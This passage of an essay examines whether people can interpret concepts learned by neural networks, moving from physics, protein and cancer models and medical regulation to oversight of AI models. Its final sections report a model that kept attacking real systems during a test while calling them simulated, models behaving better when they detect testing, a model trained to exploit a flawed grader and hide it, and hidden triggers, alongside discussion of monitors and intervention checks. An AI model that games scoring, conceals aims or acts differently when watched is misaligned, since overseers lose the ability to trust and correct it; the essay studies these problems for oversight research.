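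Finally, they looked for individual features using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild the first network's internal states by adding a few items from a large dictionary of learned directions. They required a feature to affect the output, match a known quantity, and reappear when they retrained the dictionary from a different start. Of 12,211 features in the layer they studied most closely, none met all three requirements after they corrected for the number of tests. But whole groups of features related to the jet's mass affected the output in every dictionary.

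As with the double pendulum, the information was stable, but the way the method divided it into features was not. Asking what share of a network's concepts people can translate assumes that the network contains a definite list of concepts, and in these cases it may not. A statement about performance, such as "known quantities account for at least 60% accuracy", avoids that assumption but doesn't identify anything that is missing.

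Schwartz was more open to translation in an earlier essay, *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics* (2021). He wrote that physicists may have overlooked some traditional descriptions and will certainly learn some things by finding them, but that the rest may take more than a human lifetime to learn. He also suggested building new intuitions from new terms instead of forcing machines into "our traditional worldview", which is close to the view that people should learn machine concepts. The later experiments support the idea that physicists overlooked some traditional descriptions. They don't settle whether the rest would take more than a lifetime to learn, since an unexplained gap could come from an alien concept, a familiar quantity nobody has tried, or hundreds of small effects with nothing interesting in common.

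### Readable concepts from the start

Some researchers avoid the problem of translation by making a program write its concepts in a readable language. Physicists at Peking University did this in 2025 with a system called AI-Newton. It builds new quantities out of simpler ones, records each definition in symbols, and looks for laws that connect the quantities. It can define mass, for example, by how far an object stretches a particular spring, and people can read that definition without examining any network. The system rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation from noisy simulated experiments. But the laws it found were already known, and it can find only concepts that can be expressed in the language its designers chose.

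Biologists more often start with an opaque model and search it for features afterwards. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, much as other language models learn from text. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou used sparse autoencoders to extract features from one of these models, ESM-2. Many of the features matched labels in protein databases, such as binding sites. Others seemed coherent but matched no existing label. Simon and Zou also used features to suggest labels missing from the databases.

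An unlabelled feature like this is closer to group D than anything in the pendulum experiments is. Biologists could test it by intervention, as they could test D. They could change the amino acids that activate the feature and check whether the protein behaves differently. But they would need controls like those of Neeraj and Sarkar, who warn that a sparse autoencoder can score just as well on the usual measures of quality when applied to an untrained network.

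### Whether any of this is conceptually new

Ratti distinguishes three grades of novelty that machine learning might bring to molecular biology. In the weakest, biologists add another model to a family they already accept. They might explain group D by a familiar mechanism that involves an unfamiliar gene. In the middle grade, they have to change the family of models, for instance because D tumours spread in a way that the accepted mechanism rules out. In the strongest, they change the concepts they use to describe the phenomena, perhaps by giving up the idea that D tumours are a type of cancer.

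Ratti thinks that only the weakest grade occurs in practice, because biologists use existing theory to judge surprising outputs. The middle grade is possible in principle, but the strongest is not, because someone must use existing concepts either to label the training examples or to interpret the groups a model finds in unlabeled data.

Boge's doubts are more about understanding than discovery. To learn about a mechanism from a network, scientists need concepts for its inputs and outputs, and enough background knowledge to connect what the network has learned with the phenomenon. Boge therefore doubts that networks will lead to new concepts where there is little theory, though he accepts that they might sometimes stimulate a radical change. He also thinks recognising another example of a known type is usually a weaker result than finding a new type.

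Champion replies that both arguments depend on the doubtful premise that a model designed with existing concepts cannot lead to an important change in them. As with the aftershocks, a label may identify something without explaining it. Physicists can train a network with no label more specific than "anomaly" and then study what it picks out. Scientists may also go back and forth between identifying a phenomenon and revising their idea of what it is. Champion adds that a result can be new in an important way without changing concepts, because it surprises scientists or shows them the use of something they had overlooked. This can be true even if people and machines made the discovery together.

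The W boson study supports Champion's point about labels. The labels indicated only whether a jet came from a W boson, but the search led to a quantity that earlier studies of these jets had not used. By Ratti's standards the quantity would still be a modest novelty, since it belonged to a family physicists had already defined. A search through a fixed list can't return anything outside the list, so the success of such searches is weak evidence that networks contain nothing more unusual.

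SciNet's model of the planets is a better test of the premise. Its inputs and predictions were angles as seen from the Earth, yet its latent variables described the planets as seen from the Sun. In 1500 that would have been a change of the strongest kind. Existing concepts in the data did not prevent it, although the researchers helped produce it by requiring variables that change steadily. An astronomer in 1500 would have seen only two numbers that grew by a fixed amount each week, and would have had to think of measuring the angles from the Sun to recognise what they meant.

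## How the need for interpretability depends on the use

An astronomer in 1500 who only wanted to predict where Mars would be next month could have used SciNet's two numbers without knowing what they meant, but one who wanted to know how the planets are arranged would have needed an explanation of them. Ratti makes a similar point about cancer research, where the same opaque model can be adequate for one aim but not for another.

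### Sorting tumours and explaining them

Cancer biologists want to know the mechanism that produces a tumour, but Ratti and a co-author concluded that biologists can't learn it from a large network. Biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular classes, which doesn't require matching the network's components with genes and processes. They can compare the classes with clinical and laboratory measurements to check that each one is coherent and picks out a stable condition. In Ratti's terms, the model can meet the tracking condition for classification while failing it for explanation.

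Checking whether the groups are stable is a stricter test than checking for a good held-out score. Suppose the invented hospital took a second sample from each patient a week later and froze it immediately. Group D tumours should mostly fall into D again. If group E consists only of samples that were frozen late, its members should scatter among the other groups.

Even in classification, people have to decide which mistakes matter most. Suppose a network flags patients whose cancer it expects to return. Its precision P is the share of flagged patients whose cancer does return, and its recall R is the share of returning cancers that it flags. A common score combines the two:

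F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A larger β gives more weight to recall. If one network has 90% precision and 60% recall, and another has the reverse, both score 0.72 when β is 1. When β is 2, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82, and when β is ½ the scores swap. A hospital that offers flagged patients an extra scan should prefer the second network, because missed cancers are the greater worry. If it offers them a harsh drug instead, it may prefer the first. Doctors can make this choice without knowing how either network works, and Ratti counts such choices as part of the control people keep over opaque models.

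Ratti also warns that adopting a tool can change a field's goals. The philosopher Hans Radder argued that a technology works only if the people around it behave in ways that suit it. Molecular biologists regard explaining mechanisms as the goal of their field, but large networks are much better at classifying than at explaining. Biologists who adopt them will tend to choose questions that suit the networks, and so shift towards prediction. Ratti thinks this is already happening in biology, and that all scientific methods probably have some effect of this kind.

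This complicates the advice to match the requirement to the use, because the tools help determine the use. If the hospital only asks whether group D is good enough for classification, D may pass every test without anyone doing the study that would explain it.

### Medicines without a known mechanism

Ratti cites a similar argument by the philosopher Alex John London. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London pointed out that doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though how it works is still uncertain. These treatments were justified by evidence that they helped patients. London concluded that medicine should not insist on explainable software if that means less accuracy, since much of medicine would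 fail the same requirement.

The argument supports using group D as a tool, provided the evidence for it is as good as the evidence for a drug, and a high score on held-out data does not meet that standard.

Regulators take a broadly similar view of AI-derived biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or its likely course. In its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) treats models with huge numbers of parameters and non-transparent designs as a source of new risks. According to Westman's slides on the paper, the agency prefers transparent models, other things being equal. Developers may use an opaque model if they need it for satisfactory performance, but they must validate it more strictly and should use explanation techniques whenever possible. In low-risk settings, a test on past data not used in training may be enough.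 The agency also encourages developers to train on earlier data and test on later data, which could expose a pattern that holds only until a hospital changes its routines.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. On 4 May 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared ArteraAI Breast, which analyses digital images to estimate the likely course of breast cancer, as "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market. According to its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the agency also authorised the company's plan for adding further scanners and file formats. The FDA therefore assesses the equipment too, as it should if a new scanner could move patients from one risk group to another.

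In an earlier order on the company's prostate cancer software, the FDA stated the general standard as "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of the device" for its intended use. Under this standard, the agency can accept the software as a tool and clear it without deciding whether the patterns it relies on are real features of tumours.

The intended use matters because forecasting an illness is different from choosing a treatment. According to Medical Device Developments' *ArteraAI Prostate software secures FDA de novo authorisation*, the company says that its prostate test does both and that several large randomised trials support the approach. The FDA's category for the breast cancer software mentions only prognosis.

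Suppose that with standard care, 40% of D patients and 80% of other patients survive for five years. If a new drug raises these figures to 50% and 90%, D still predicts survival but gives doctors no reason to reserve the drug for D patients. If the drug instead raises survival to 60% among D patients and leaves it at 80% among the others, only D patients benefit. However well the network predicts survival under standard care, researchers need data on patients who received the drug to know which case is true. They can get this from a randomised trial that compares the drug's effect in D patients and other patients, without translating D.

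Some AI tools for pathology need no translation because their output is already in human terms. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* accepted AIM-NASH as an aid to pathologists in trials of treatments for a liver disease. The tool scores biopsies for fat, swollen cells, inflammation and scarring. The FDA has also backed it, and it uses the standard scoring system, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*. A pathologist who doubts a score can examine the same biopsy and give their own.

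Another tool measures something people can define but would struggle to judge by eye. It calculates a "normalized membrane ratio", which describes how much of the protein TROP2 lies in the membranes of tumour cells, and uses a fixed cutoff to classify the tumour as positive or negative. OncLive's *VENTANA TROP2 EPR20043 RxDx Device Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* describes the tool's intended role in choosing lung cancer patients for a drug. The designation can speed up the FDA's review but is not an approval. If group D had a definition like this, another laboratory could apply the result of a drug trial without running the hospital's network.

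### A proof checker and a clinical trial

In mathematics, people can be certain of a result that nobody fully understands. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must always stay smooth. About ten thousand AI agents worked on the solution and exchanged millions of messages.

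Nobody has to read those messages to trust the result, because OpenAI also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. People still need to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intend, but that statement is short and uses familiar concepts. The proof itself can define any number of unfamiliar concepts without making the conclusion less certain.

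Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will increasingly be able to verify machines' discoveries before understanding them. Sometimes people can study the argument soon afterwards. For example, after another OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked and analysed its argument.

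Whether verification is enough depends on how the result will be used. A mathematician who wants to use a theorem in their own work can rely on a computer-checked proof without reading it. Someone who wants to know why the theorem holds, or to adapt the method to another problem, needs to understand the ideas in the proof.

Nobody can verify group D in this way. A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from stated premises, and mathematicians are free to choose their premises and definitions. Researchers could use a proof checker to prove some properties of the hospital's network, for example that no change of less than 1% in the measurements would move a particular sample from D to B. But they couldn't prove that D tumours respond to a drug, because the response depends on the tumours and doesn't follow from the network's weights.

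A proof also covers every case. Mathematicians don't accept a claim about all numbers just because it has held for every number anyone has tried, but doctors always have to rely on a sample. If none of 300 D patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be 1%, because a trial of that size would miss such a side effect about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even that calculation assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial.

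### Concepts that guide an AI model's conduct

AI models now write software and operate computers, so some of their internal concepts affect what they do, and people need to oversee the models. Doctors can check a claim about group D against patients, whose illness doesn't depend on the network. It is less clear how anyone could independently check a concept that guides a model's behaviour.

A model's written reasoning is not enough to show what it believes. Pierucci and colleagues describe an incident in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation but reached real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. In its reasoning, one model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic concluded that people shouldn't infer what the model believed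 from its written reasoning alone.

Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to look for what they call *xeno-representations*, distinctions that a model uses but for which people have no adequate concept. These need not be alien concepts in the sense of ones people could never learn. A candidate has to meet three conditions: researchers can find it repeatedly, changing it alters the model's behaviour, and attempts to describe it in words give weak or unstable results. The second condition requires that

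P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

where Z is the internal state, δ is the change researchers make to it, and Y is something the model then does, such as refusing a request. Researchers should also make random changes of the same size, to check that the effect isn't just general disruption.

The paper argues that such distinctions are possible because a system's N possible states can be divided into two sets in 2ᴺ ways, far more than people could usefully describe. The count is correct but shows little, since a thermometer with 100 marks has more than 10³⁰ such divisions and nobody thinks it uses them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which distinctions a model uses, and their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical.

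Behaviour under intervention is the closest counterpart to the hospital's patients. It is better in one respect, because researchers can rerun the same model many times from the same starting point, changing only one thing. But a model may behave better when it detects a test, whereas a tumour doesn't grow more slowly because it is in a trial. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which models' explicit reasoning about being tested reduced their covert misbehaviour, and removing that reasoning increased it. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be poor evidence of how a model will behave in use.

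### Putting internal states into words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to translate a model's internal states directly into English. One copy of the model receives an activation h, the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at one point in a text, and writes a short description of it. Another copy reads only the description and estimates the original numbers as ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average.

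That goal doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments the descriptions sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the writer for departing too far from the style of those summaries.

The descriptions have led to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers could therefore check their suspicion against the training data, without relying on the descriptions.

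In another experiment, the researchers used a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. With the help of the descriptions, AI agents investigating the model could identify this cause, even without access to its training data. The researchers could check the agents' conclusion because they had planted the behavior themselves. Nobody has a known answer to check against for an ordinary model that may have acquired a hidden aim by accident.

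*Evaluation awareness*, where a model represents that someone is testing it, is hard to test for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe what the model believed, so they checked whether signs of awareness in the descriptions changed as expected. The signs appeared in 4% of a sample of real coding conversations, but in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed equally common.

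Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that these results show only that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that detected artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way as a belief about being tested. Researchers might partly tell the two apart by using real requests that look artificial.

Their more general objection is that a description can identify a state without explaining what it does. Suppose a description reads: "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news." The first part may be enough to reconstruct the state, so the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score. An experiment that changed the state and observed the model's answers could test the second part.

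Other results support this worry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate did not fall during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which reconstruction depended on a description's wording even though what the description said was false.

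Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden aims and deception, where overseers need them most. They propose stricter standards for higher-stakes uses. Descriptions with a known error rate may be enough for deciding where to look next. In a safety audit, a claim about what a state does should pass an intervention test before auditors record it as a finding.

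Descriptions in English can also miss concepts that English has no words for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model may be unable to put a hidden trigger for bad behaviour into words, even when other methods can detect it. A fluent description of something more familiar might then falsely reassure people.

### Alarms that nobody can interpret

Overseers can make some use of a concept without translating it. If an internal state reliably appears before an agent deletes files without permission, overseers can have a program stop the agent whenever that state appears. This doesn't depend on explanatory optimism, unlike a plan to oversee AI by interpreting its internal states.

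But such alarms soon require human judgement. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and an alarm catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its warnings will be correct. A reviewer who doesn't know what the state represents has to judge each warning from the action alone. If the action looks harmless, as it might early in a longer plan, the reviewer has little basis for deciding whether the warning is correct.

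Researchers can also rely on an uninterpreted alarm only for the kinds of behaviour they have tested it on. They need to know more about the state it detects to predict what that state would lead a model to do in a new situation. They might learn this from many examples and interventions, as pathologists could learn group D, without finding an equivalent in ordinary English.

The table compares what four uses of a machine concept require.

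| Use | Evidence needed | Is translation or teaching needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, such as forecasting survival | Tests at new sites and on later patients; agreement with clinical and laboratory measures; new checks when equipment changes | Neither, though a translation may expose a shortcut that the tests miss |
| Intervention, such as choosing a drug | A randomised trial showing which patients benefit | Neither, if doctors keep using the same validated network; to apply the result without it, they need a definition or training |
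| Explanation, such as finding a tumour's cause | Experiments that change the supposed cause, and outside evidence connecting it with the disease | One or the other, because people must be able to reason with the concept |
| Oversight of an AI model | Interventions on the internal state; tests the model can't distinguish from real use; trials with planted behaviour | Neither for an alarm about a known behaviour; one or the other for judging unclear warnings and anticipating new behaviour |
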